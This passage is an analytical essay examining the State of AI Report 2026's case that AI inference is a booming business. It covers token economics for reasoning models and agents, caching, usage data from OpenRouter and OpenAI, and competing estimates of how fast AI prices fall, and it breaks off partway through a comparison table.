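# AI inference demand and the economics of computing in the State of AI Report 2026

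## The report and its argument about inference

The State of AI Report is a free annual survey of artificial intelligence that Nathan Benaich, a venture capital investor, has edited since 2018. His firm, Air Street Capital, released the ninth edition, *State of AI Report 2026*, on October 8, 2026. It covers subjects including research, robotics, politics and safety. Benaich (2026) argues that inference, running trained AI models to produce answers, "is becoming a vast business" and that meeting the demand takes extraordinary investment.

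The edition is a 244-slide PDF. Benaich introduced it with an essay on the main stories, and Air Street also regrouped the slides into web pages on nine topics. According to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary from a Korean developers' forum, each page opens with an introduction in Benaich's own voice, followed by findings, downloadable data tables, common questions and a dated list of sources. The forum's reviewer was most struck by how often the pages explain what a number does not measure. The pages include cautions, for instance, against adding a data center company's contracted electricity to the electricity it already uses, or treating money that governments have pledged as money spent.

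PyTorchKR also warns that the document contains a good deal of first-person opinion from an investor. In the launch essay, for example, Benaich cites data from Standard Metrics, which collects startups' financial figures. Upper-quartile growth over a year was 256% for young companies built around AI and 90% for companies that added AI to existing software. Benaich notes that the comparison does not establish that adopting AI causes faster growth, "but I suspect that it does."

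### Authorship and interests

Benaich holds a PhD in computational biology and cancer research and has invested in AI companies since 2013. Ian Hogarth wrote the report with him until 2022. Benaich has since been the sole author, with help from Air Street's team. The report is a small production. Benaich advertises for a research assistant on the 2026 edition in *Full Reference for LLMs*, a fact sheet for language models on the report's website. The job pays up to $3,000 for about 30 days' work, which includes fact-checking and coordinating peer review.

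Air Street invests between $500,000 and $10 million in each company it backs, from a startup's first outside funding through its growth stage. It favors business software, developer tools, biotechnology, security and defense. The firm publishes a report on how fast AI is growing, and it makes money when the AI companies it backs grow.

The fact sheet nevertheless calls the report independent because it is "not sponsored by any AI vendor or lab". The State of AI Report's *About The State of AI* also contrasts it with vendor-sponsored reports, and mentions that Benaich works with "researchers, investors, and practitioners" at the frontier of the field. Independence in this sense concerns who pays for the report, not what the author owns. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the previous edition published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, mentions that Benaich "acknowledges unspecified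 conflicts of interest".

Benaich discloses some of those interests in the 2026 essay, where he names five companies as his own investments: Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey in the passage on robotics, and Profluent, which designs proteins. None of the five supplies a headline figure about inference. The interest that matters here is broader, because a fund that backs AI startups gains when customers and other investors expect the whole market to expand. Many such startups also buy inference, so they gain when somebody else pays to make it plentiful. This doesn't make any of the numbers wrong, and most of them come from other organizations, but it is a reason to be most careful in checking the reasoning that connects them.

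### How past forecasts scored

Each edition closes with about ten forecasts for the coming twelve months, and Benaich grades them a year later as hits, partials or misses. According to the audit on the State of AI Report site, he has graded 59 forecasts from the 2018 to 2024 editions, with 31 hits, 8 partials and 20 misses. The hit rate is 53% if only full hits count, or 59% if a partial counts as half. The ten forecasts from 2025 did worse, with two hits, five partials and three misses, lowering the rate of full hits across all 69 forecasts to 48%.

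The audit is right that the 48% figure should not be compared with a coin flip, because many of the forecasts name unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover within the year. Only one edition can be compared with outside expectations. In late 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus asked its users how many of that year's eight forecasts the report's authors would later judge true. Metaculus' *Correct State of AI Report 2020 Predictions* (2020) records a median guess of about four from 31 users, and the authors later judged five true.

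The report's marking of its own forecasts deserves some suspicion. In 2023 the report forecast that a large AI company would buy a maker of inference chips as inference work and its costs grew. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists this as a hit, noting that the 2024 slides had broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". It cites no acquisition as evidence, only that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly raising huge sums and that large cloud companies were designing their own chips. According to the audit, nobody edits a forecast's wording after publication, but this forecast's wording was changed.

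Results also differ a lot by subject. Up to the 2024 edition, forecasts about what AI companies would do scored 75% with half credit, and forecasts about investment scored 38%. There were only four investment forecasts, so the gap may be mostly luck. One of the misses was a 2023 forecast that financial institutions would launch debt funds for AI chips. A year later Benaich found "no debt route yet", but his 2026 essay describes a partnership between the chipmaker NVIDIA and six financial institutions that aims to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The forecast now looks more early than wrong, which fits the audit's conclusion that the misses were errors of timing.

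An incorrect forecast from 2025 bears more directly on demand for AI agents. The forecast was that a major retailer would report over 5% of its online sales from purchases that agents completed, and that spending on advertising by AI agents would reach $5 billion. Benaich found no evidence of either.

### Training, inference and who runs the computers

Developers first train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, using an enormous body of text and other data, until its outputs are good. Training costs a lot, and developers pay for it before the model earns anything. Inference is running the trained model to answer people's questions. Each answer uses chip time and electricity, so a popular model keeps costing money for as long as people use it.

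Training and inference also need different kinds of data centers. In a policy paper on infrastructure, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it expects that training the most advanced models will require data centers of 5 gigawatts in 2028, several times the output of a large nuclear reactor. The paper describes a broad network of data centers around the country for inference.

Providers measure inference in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word article is about 2,000 tokens. Business customers generally pay by the token, either to the model's developer or through a cloud company. Subscribers pay a monthly fee, but the provider still has to produce the tokens.

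Reasoning models and agents have raised the number of tokens used to handle a single request. A reasoning model generates tokens for intermediate working before it answers, and it may try an approach, check it and start again. An agent is a system in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. An agent asked to repair a program might read the code, change a line, run a test, read the error message and try something else, calling the model again at each step.

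Most of this computing takes place in data centers that belong to a few kinds of company. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are the largest operators. They sell all kinds of computing and also use a lot of it themselves. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Hyperscalers that run short of capacity rent it from neoclouds. The leases of this kind that BNEF, Bloomberg's energy research company, tracked over the six months to March 2026 could together be worth more than $100 billion.

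### What the 2025 edition claimed

Most of the 2026 report's argument was already in place a year earlier. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) called 2025 "the year reasoning got real", because progress increasingly came from what a model did before it gave its answer. *2025 Year in Review*, from the newsletter Air Street Press, described computing done when a model is used as a new way to scale AI, alongside the older way of training on more data with more chips. Agents were only starting to use computers and carry information between tasks, and Benaich left open whether they could finish long jobs reliably.

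The 2025 edition announced an "industrial era" in AI infrastructure. Its main example was Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of investment and 10 gigawatts of capacity over four years, though Benaich warned in a chart caption that announced capacity is not operating capacity. *The Year AI Went Industrial* summarized the edition's thesis as a shift in the constraints on AI from technical limits to capital, politics and physics.

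The evidence on paying customers was weaker. According to Benaich's fact sheet, 44% of US businesses paid for AI tools in 2025, up from 5% in 2023. The figure probably covers a narrower group than all US businesses, since the edition's chart of paid adoption covers customers of Ramp, a corporate card issuer. Benaich wrote at the time that the strongest commercial evidence came from particular groups of companies, "each with its own limits".

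By 2026 inference had become a leading theme, and the subtitle of the launch post, Benaich's *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026), lists "booming inference" among the year's four.

### The argument in premises

Benaich does not number his premises, but the launch essay presents them in this order:

1. Agents call trained models again and again as they work, so demand for inference recurs. It reaches providers through subscriptions, through APIs (the interfaces by which one program calls another) and through rented infrastructure.
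2. A given level of performance is getting cheaper fast, which makes more work worth delegating. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of tests has fallen 47% each quarter since 2023.
3. Revenue is growing accordingly. The combined run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue multiplied up to a full year, reached $105 billion by late summer 2026, from about $30 billion at the start of the year.
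4. Serving the demand takes extraordinary investment. Four US hyperscalers expect to put about $733 billion into capital expenditure in 2026, that is, into long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. CoreWeave reported 1.5 gigawatts of active power at the end of June.

Taken alone, the second premise could point to a shrinking business. If the same work costs about half as much three months later, customers who want only that work will spend less. For revenue to rise, customers have to buy much more of it or move on to harder work that costs more. Benaich assumes that they do when he describes work becoming "economical to delegate", and his evidence is the revenue figures in the third premise. These figures are reasonable evidence that total spending has gone up, but they do not separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of better models, which would have attracted customers at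 the old prices too.

There is also a gap between the third and fourth premises, because they concern different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic collect the $105 billion, while the hyperscalers spend the $733 billion. The labs are also customers of the hyperscalers. S&P Global (2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium AI chips bring in revenue at a rate of several billion dollars a year, largely because of Anthropic's commitment to use 500,000 of them. It also reports that Anthropic has made similar commitments to Google and Microsoft. Part of a lab's revenue thus becomes revenue for its suppliers, so adding the two together would count the same dollars twice.

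Taken together, the four premises support the claim that inference is a vast business, if that means a business with vast sales. They also support the claim that it absorbs a vast amount of capital. Somebody deciding whether to supply that capital needs one more:

5. The revenue will repay the investment.

The launch essay contains no argument for this. Benaich compares the inference market to a waterfall, with companies rushing to it carrying empty buckets, and suggests that those who do not reach the frontier of model-building can "live long enough to serve inference". The water represents revenue, but he does not discuss the cost of serving inference. The passage on infrastructure covers who can raise the money and where residents will allow construction, and gives no profit margin or expected return. He does write that investors must decide "well before the answer appears in revenue",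 but he is referring to shareholders in older software companies, who have to guess whether agents will ruin those companies or enlarge their markets. The essay condenses 244 slides, so the full edition may discuss repayment. It is still an odd omission from an investor's summary, given that other investors were already worried about it. BNEF found that three of the four hyperscalers lost market value after their most recent earnings calls, with their heavy capital commitments weighing on the shares.

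Benaich also did not include the fifth premise among his forecasts, where he would have had to grade it. The State of AI Report site lists nine forecasts for 2027, including purchases by AI agents, the theft of a model and new cyberdefense products. None sets a threshold for inference revenue, prices or the return on a data center. The forecast with the largest economic consequences is, in full, "AGI 2027", with no definition or test. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

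## Why reasoning models and agents use so much computing

Benaich's first premise is that agents call a trained model repeatedly, which creates recurring demand for inference. The amount of computing depends on what a chip does during each call, how many calls an agent makes and how much text each call carries.

### Reading a question and writing the answer

To answer a question, a chip combines the text with the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) in two stages, called prefill and decode.

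During prefill, the whole input is available from the start, so the chip can process all its tokens in parallel. It fetches a block of weights from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens before fetching the next. AI chips excel at this kind of bulk multiplication, and the speed of their arithmetic usually limits how fast prefill runs.

For every token, the chip also stores intermediate results called keys and values in a key-value cache. Roughly, a token's key determines how much it counts when the model processes later tokens, and its value is the information it contributes. Without the cache, the chip would have to process the whole text again for each new token.

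In decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For each token, it has to fetch the weights again, along with the key-value cache for all the text so far. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a standard formula for how this limits a chip's speed. The speed is at most the smaller of P and B × I, where P is the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, B is its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can fetch each second) and I is the number of operations it performs on each byte. In decode, I is so small that B × I is far below P, so the arithmetic units sit idle.

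NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin chip has eight stacks of memory, each delivering up to 2,048 gigabytes a second, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). Together, the stacks deliver up to about 16,000 gigabytes a second. If a model had to read 160 gigabytes of weights from memory for every token, the chip could generate at most about 100 tokens a second for a single user, however fast it did the arithmetic.

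Providers get around this by batching, or serving many users at once. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for everybody's next token, so with 50 users it could generate up to 5,000 tokens a second in total. Batching helps less with the key-value cache, because each user has a separate one and the chip has to fetch them all. The caches also have to fit in memory. *Gossamer* (2026), a paper on compressing them, explains that each cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and that memory soon limits how many requests a chip can handle together. Suppose a chip has 100 gigabytes of memory left after loading the weights. If each conversation takes up 2 gigabytes, the chip can serve 50 users. If conversations become ten times as long, it can serve only five, and the cost of running it is split among five users instead of 50.

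Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, report that NVIDIA's chips became 80 times faster at one kind of arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use also became about a third more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory got cheaper over a similar period. Unexpected demand then drove up all memory prices in 2026.

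### Longer answers

Most of the extra load from reasoning models falls on decode, the stage where chips are least efficient. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) puts an ordinary chat answer at about 500 tokens, while a reasoning model's working can run to more than 10,000. Each token requires another pass through the weights, so 10,000 tokens take about 20 times as many passes as a chat answer. In the paper's measurements, decode took over 99% of the time for reasoning work.

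The work of reading the cache grows even faster, because the chip reads all the earlier tokens each time it generates a new one. With p tokens of input and t tokens of output, it reads pt + t(t−1)/2 cached tokens in all. For a 1,000-token question, a 500-token answer requires about 625,000 of these reads and a 10,000-token answer about 60 million, or 96 times as many. Engineers have found ways to shrink the cache or skip parts of it, so the increase is often smaller in practice. But a long answer also keeps memory unavailable to other users for longer.

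### How an agent's reading adds up

An agent mostly increases the amount of input a model has to process. A model generally keeps nothing from one call to the next, so with each call the software around it has to resend the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the results of its earlier steps.

Suppose an agent starts with c tokens of context, adds d tokens at each step and takes n steps. The first step reads c tokens, the second reads c + d, and the last reads c + (n−1)d. Adding these up gives the total input:

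nc + dn(n−1)/2

*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) used standing instructions of 10,000 tokens in tests of 500 agent sessions. If an agent starts with that much context (c = 10,000) and adds 2,000 tokens at each of 50 steps, it reads 2.95 million tokens in total, compared with 10,000 for a single question with the same starting context. Only 108,000 of the 2.95 million tokens are new, and the rest are tokens the agent has already read in earlier steps.

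The second term in the formula grows with the square of the number of steps, so long tasks use disproportionately more tokens. With 100 steps the agent reads 10.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many as with 50. Developers can slow this growth by trimming old material. Programming agents, at least, have plenty to trim. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) describes one test in which reading files and code took up 76% of an agent's tokens, and edits took up 12%.

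Measurements of real agents show a gap at least as large as the one in the example. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents based on eight models attempt 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a one-round puzzle about code. These ratios compare different jobs, since repairing a program takes more work than discussing one, but input clearly accounted for most of the gap. Steady additions to the context make input grow quadratically, as in the formula, although the paper calls the growth exponential. Input also dominates ordinary office use. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) examined 3.1 million agent calls at the software company JetBrains and found that the median call sent the model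 about 400 times as many tokens as it got back.

### What caching saves

Much of this repeated reading is avoidable. If a new call begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the keys and values already computed for that text and process only what comes after, as OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* explains. Providers pass on part of the saving. *Cache is Crucial* (2026), a newsletter from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, reports that cached tokens generally cost a tenth of the normal input price on leading models and a twentieth on some of the newest.

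With caching, the 108,000 new tokens in the 50-step example are charged at full price and the other 2,842,000 at a tenth of it. The input bill equals the price of 392,200 full-price tokens. Without caching, it would be about 7.5 times as high.

| Steps | Input tokens read | New tokens | Bill with caching, in full-price tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | none |
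| 10 | 190,000 | 28,000 | 44,200 | 4.3-fold |
| 50 | 2,950,000 | 108,000 | 392,200 | 7.5-fold |
| 100 | 10,900,000 | 208,000 | 1,277,200 | 8.5-fold |

The reduction cannot exceed tenfold at this discount, and the bill still grows faster than the number of steps. The example also assumes that the cache works every time, so 96% of the input in the 50-step case gets the discount. In practice, a cache may expire while the agent waits, and some providers charge extra to store it. OpenRouter found that cached input made up just under 90% of agents' tokens in September 2026, up from about 60% in January.

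Bai and colleagues found that cached tokens, though discounted, were the largest part of the bill for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though output tokens cost about 80 times as much each. OpenRouter calculates that cached tokens make up about a third of a typical agent's bill at a newer model's prices. The difference may come from the mix of tokens, because an agent working through one test problem without a break can use the cache more consistently than the varied traffic of a marketplace.

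A 7.5-fold cut in the bill does not mean the provider does 7.5 times less computing. Caching removes most of the repeated work in prefill, but in decode the chip still has to hold the keys and values for the entire context in memory and read them for every token it generates. A cached token therefore still takes up some of the memory that limits how many users a chip can serve.

### OpenRouter's count

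The best public data on how fast agents' use is growing also come from OpenRouter. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026), which is separate from Benaich's report, covers 209 billion requests between December 2025 and November 2026. The platform processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of December 1, 2025, and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, about 46 times as many.

To separate agents from people, OpenRouter scores each API key from 0 to 1 every month. An API key is a code that identifies a customer's software. The score is based on seven signals, including how often the key calls tools and how quickly one request follows another. OpenRouter labels a key agentic at 0.5 or above, human below 0.25, and mixed in between. Agentic keys' share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. If those monthly shares also held in the first and last weeks, agentic use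 grew nearly 200-fold over the year and all other use about 12-fold.

OpenRouter points out that its labels describe behavior, and a person may be closely supervising an "agentic" key. Some of the differences it reports between the groups also partly reflect how it sorted the keys. In October, agentic keys used a tool in 80% of requests and human keys in 1%, but tool use was one of the sorting signals. Request length is better evidence because OpenRouter does not name it as a signal. The average agentic request had 86,200 tokens, and the average human request had about 3,500. By this measure, the 50-step example above is not exaggerated, since its average step reads 59,000 tokens.

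OpenRouter acknowledges that it "isn't the whole market", and it may be an unusual part of it. Its customers are developers who want to choose among many models through one connection. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, handled 78% of its tokens in the week of November 23. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, estimated in the summer that the platform carried about 1% of the world's inference, half of it from the United States, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), a Chinese news article. Aubakirova and Midha's *State of AI* (2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter's traffic, reports that OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenRouter was processing over 1 trillion.

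A marketplace can also grow because customers move to it from elsewhere. OpenRouter was processing 28 trillion tokens a week in August, according to the same Chinese account, and more than 127 trillion a week from the week of September 28. People's working habits are unlikely to have changed that much in just over a month, so the jump probably includes large new customers or a difference in what the two figures count. The starting point for the year's growth is also uncertain. Over 1 trillion tokens a day is more than 7 trillion a week, but OpenRouter's later study gives 5.4 trillion for the following week. Starting from 7 trillion, the year's growth would be about 36-fold instead of 46-fold. The growth is very large either way, but neither multiple can be assumed to hold for the other 99% of the market.

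### OpenAI's study of who uses agents

Benaich's essay cites an OpenAI study on the spread of agents that found the fastest growth among people who are not software developers, including those in legal, sales, recruiting and marketing jobs. The description matches Johnston, Holtz and colleagues' *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which analyzes the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. They used automated classifiers to sort requests, so no researcher had to read users' messages.

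The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Growth since August 2025 had been faster among non-developers, meaning people whose recent requests were mostly not about software. During that time, OpenAI also released desktop apps for Codex and opened it to free accounts, so part of the growth reflects easier access.

Benaich notes that non-developers' use started small, and much of it was still small in June. Fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% of people with accounts through an organization. Among legal staff at organizations, the average user produced only 1.9% of their output tokens with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT. Fast growth in such a group is still weak evidence about total demand.

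The study's data on usage per person support the premise more strongly. Fewer than 1% of individual users had tried Codex, but they generated 16.5% of all individual users' output tokens with it, at least 16 times their share of users. In organizations, the 17.3% of users who used Codex generated 63.3% of output tokens with it. These figures exclude input tokens, where agents differ most from chatbots, so the gap in total tokens is probably wider. A small number of people who switch to agents can therefore raise demand a great deal. But heavy users may have adopted Codex first, and later adopters may never use it as much.

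Tasks are also getting bigger. Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The estimates come from a tiny sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. If they are roughly right, many agents are now taking more steps, and the agent formula shows how quickly that increases the amount of text they process.

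The change has gone much further inside OpenAI. Legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January. By early April it produced about a fifth of the output in such departments, and within another month about three quarters. But Johnston and colleagues do not consider the company typical. Its employees know the product well, received training and had no limits on how much they used. Their experience shows how fast office workers can switch to agents when somebody else pays for the tokens, which is not quite the same as demand from paying customers.

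### What a token count leaves out

Equal numbers of tokens can require very different amounts of computing. A new input token goes through prefill, a cached one mostly skips it, and an output token needs its own pass through the model's weights. Small models also do far less work per token than large ones. In November, agentic keys accounted for 79% of tokens on OpenRouter, 54% of spending and 21% of requests. Of these three measures, spending is probably the best guide to computing, though it also reflects providers' prices.

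Using fewer tokens does not always save money either. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens from an agent's tool results. The bill rose 6.8% because the agent took extra steps to recover the missing information.

Using more tokens also doesn't reliably improve the work. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then stopped improving. In the expensive runs, the agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Agents also tended to use more tokens on problems that none of the models could solve, apparently because they had no good way to detect when to stop.

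In the JetBrains study, Agarwal and colleagues looked for the same relationship in a company's daily work. They compared the token use of 404 engineers over five weeks with their commits, the changes they saved to the company's code. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, engineers used at least 39 times as many tokens in heavy weeks as in light ones. Commits miss a lot of useful work, and in a separate survey most technical staff also used agents for things like research and planning. The study therefore shows only that a manager can't tell from a token count whether the tokens that didn't lead to more commits were wasted.

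Some companies have treated token use as a measure of productivity. Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets, and an employee at Meta built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens. Agarwal and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of employees inflating their use.

Wasted tokens still count as demand as long as somebody pays for them. The JetBrains data modestly support Benaich's claim that the demand recurs, because the engineers who used the most tokens were largely the same people throughout the five weeks. It is less certain that their employers will keep paying. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and its chief operating officer said that the link between token use and finished features "is not there yet". On OpenRouter, paid tokens grew 52-fold between early January and late November while spending grew 8.4-fold, and spending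 has fallen further behind since early October. OpenRouter suggests that businesses may have started to manage their AI costs more urgently.

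## What it means that AI is getting cheaper

Spending on OpenRouter grew more slowly than token use in 2026 because customers paid less for each token. Benaich's second premise is about the price of a fixed level of AI performance, not the price per token, and rests on the estimate that this price falls 47% a quarter. Recent estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 7% to more than 90% a year, depending on what they count.

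### Four kinds of price

People who talk about the price of AI may mean any of these:

- The list price per token is what a provider posts, usually in dollars per million tokens, with separate rates for input, cached input and output.
- The price of fixed performance is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems.
- The cost per finished task is what a customer spends to get one piece of usable work, failed attempts included.
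- The total bill is the cost per finished task multiplied by the number of tasks.

*Cost-of-Pass*, a paper on the economics of language models, accounts for failed attempts by calculating the expected cost of one correct solution. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, a customer needs 1/p attempts on average and pays c/p. If $10 attempts succeed half the time, each success costs $20 on average. This simple version assumes that the customer can recognize a correct solution at no cost, which is often untrue.

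The price per token of the best model, the price of a given level of capability and the cost of a completed task can all fall while the total bill rises. Suppose a company uses an agent to fix software bugs. In the first year, the best model costs $10 per million tokens. Each attempt takes a million tokens and half the attempts succeed, so a fixed bug costs $20. A year later, a better model costs $8 per million tokens. It uses 1.5 million tokens per attempt but succeeds 80% of the time, so a fixed bug costs $15. By then, a small model can do what the old one did, with the same number of tokens, for $1 per million. The company still chooses the better model and, pleased with the results, gives it four times as many bugs, so its total bill rises.

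| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price of the best model, per million tokens | $10 | $8 | down 20% |
| Cheapest way to get first-year performance, per fixed bug | $20 | $2 | down 90% |
| What the company pays per fixed bug | $20 | $15 | down 25% |
| Bugs fixed per month | 100 | 400 | up 4-fold |
| Monthly bill | $2,000 | $6,000 | up 3-fold |

If the company had kept its old standards and workload, it would have paid $200 a month. The provider's revenue grew because the company wanted better work and more of it, and a falling price for the same performance doesn't guarantee that customers will want either.

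### List prices in 2026

Developers have mostly kept the prices of existing models unchanged and released better models at about the same price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, largely from archived web pages. A customer who stayed with the same models from January 2025 to July 2026 would have seen list prices fall by only about 7% a year. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, because new models arrived at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it charged the same as for GPT-5.5, $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

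Some price cuts that summer were unusually large. On July 30, OpenAI reduced the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Competition seems to have played a part. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

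OpenAI then cut the price of Sol, at first for three months. VeitB (2026) announced the cut on OpenAI's developer forum on August 21, in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*, and attributed it to improving efficiency. According to another user's table in the same thread, the price fell by 20% for input and cached input and by 33% for output, so the saving depends on the mix of tokens a customer uses. A customer who uses three input tokens for every output token, without caching, would pay 29% less. For an agent whose tokens are 89% cached input, 10% new input and 1% output, which is close to what OpenRouter reports for agents, the cost would fall by 23%. At the new prices, the agent's tokens would cost about $1 per million on average, compared with $8 for the first customer's.

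The strongest models remain expensive. *commodifying thinking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable, ten times the price of the weaker Haiku 4.5. That is also about 40 times Luna's price after the cut. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk, explains that reasoning models do better on many tasks the more one spends on running them, even as any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Customers who always want the best available answer may therefore never pay less.

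### How Epoch measured the price of fixed performance

The 47% figure comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study Roodman carried out with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The main one is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology.

For each benchmark, the method starts from a fixed score. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) gives one such score, 81.25% on GPQA Diamond. The researchers then looked for the cheapest way to reach that score at different dates over about three years. According to Zhu, they compared different models and different settings of the same model, such as how long it reasons and how many tokens it may use. The cheapest way to reach 81.25% might be a strong model on a low setting or a small model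 that reasons for a long time.

The cost of answering a question is the number of tokens used multiplied by the price per token, so it falls if either one does. A model that needs 2,000 tokens at $10 per million costs 2 cents a question. If a newer model answers equally well with 1,000 tokens at $5 per million, the cost is half a cent. The list price has halved, but the price of the same performance has fallen by three quarters.

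Averaged over the benchmarks, the lowest cost fell by about 47% each quarter, leaving 53% of the previous quarter's cost. After four quarters, about 7.9% of the original cost remains (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079). That is a 12.7-fold fall per year, which Roodman rounds to 13-fold.

The rate of decline varies by subject. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the study, report that costs fell 39–43% a quarter for games and 50–52% for mathematics, which compounds to 7- to 10-fold and 16- to 19-fold over a year. Costs also fell unevenly within mathematics. According to TechSpot, the cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. A buyer with one kind of work could therefore wait a long time before their costs fall as much as the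 average.

The price decline also slows with time. When models first reach a given score, the price of that score drops by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it drops by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. To earn the same revenue from that level of performance a quarter after its debut, sellers as a group would have to sell about three times as much of it. An individual developer can avoid having to sell that much more by releasing something better.

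The price fell about 7-fold a year on the benchmark with the slowest decline and about 19-fold on the one with the fastest, and this range is a reasonable guide to the uncertainty. Roodman and Bye consider their numbers broadly representative but warn that they "should not be read as exact". They are least certain about the period before 2023, for which they have only coarser evidence, though it suggests a similar rate back to late 2021.

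They also calculate that AI has been getting cheaper six times as fast as computing did and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. But the AI data cover only a few years, while the battery data run from 1991 to 2024 and the computing data cover about 60 years, ending in 2001. Few technologies keep up their fastest pace for decades, so AI's lead would probably shrink if it were measured over a similar period.

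### The 725-fold example

Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. On January 31, 2025, OpenAI released a model in its o3 series that could do it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye put the fall at 725-fold (the rounded prices give 750-fold). At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 47-fold (13^1.5) in 18 months, so the actual fall was some 15 times as large as the trend implies.

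Much of the difference comes from where the example starts. A score of 75% was close to the best available in early 2025, and the price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. If the rate of decline slowed steadily from 66% to 32% a quarter over two years, the price would fall about 136-fold in the first 18 months.

The choice of end point probably explains most of the rest. Woolf dates Luna's announcement to June 26, 2026, just under 17 months after the o3 model's release. The 80% price cut came on July 30, one day short of 18 months after that release, so the 0.04-cent figure seems to reflect the reduced price. At Luna's original price, the fall would have been about 145-fold, much closer to what the slowing trend predicts. Customers could buy answers of that quality for 0.04 cents, but the example is a poor basis for a forecast because it combines a fast-moving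 starting point with a sudden price cut.

### Why other estimates are lower

Other researchers who track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score also find steep price falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) combines Epoch's benchmark scores with old price lists from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, and puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. An earlier Epoch study by Adamczewski and colleagues, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), found a much wider range, which Zhu summarizes as 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score chosen.

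Zhu's own index falls far more slowly. He first estimated a capability score for each model from its results on up to 64 benchmarks. He then fitted a regression, a formula that relates prices to capability:

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month) + error

Here α is a constant, β measures how much more customers pay for a more capable model, and δ measures how a given month's prices differ from those in other months after adjusting for capability. If δ falls, models of the same capability have become cheaper. Economists call this a hedonic index, and statistical agencies have used the approach for computers, which also improve while their prices stay much the same.

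By this measure, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. This is only a 1.7-fold fall each year, though it would be large in most industries.

| What is compared | Source | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|
| List price of the same model | Zhu | 7% |
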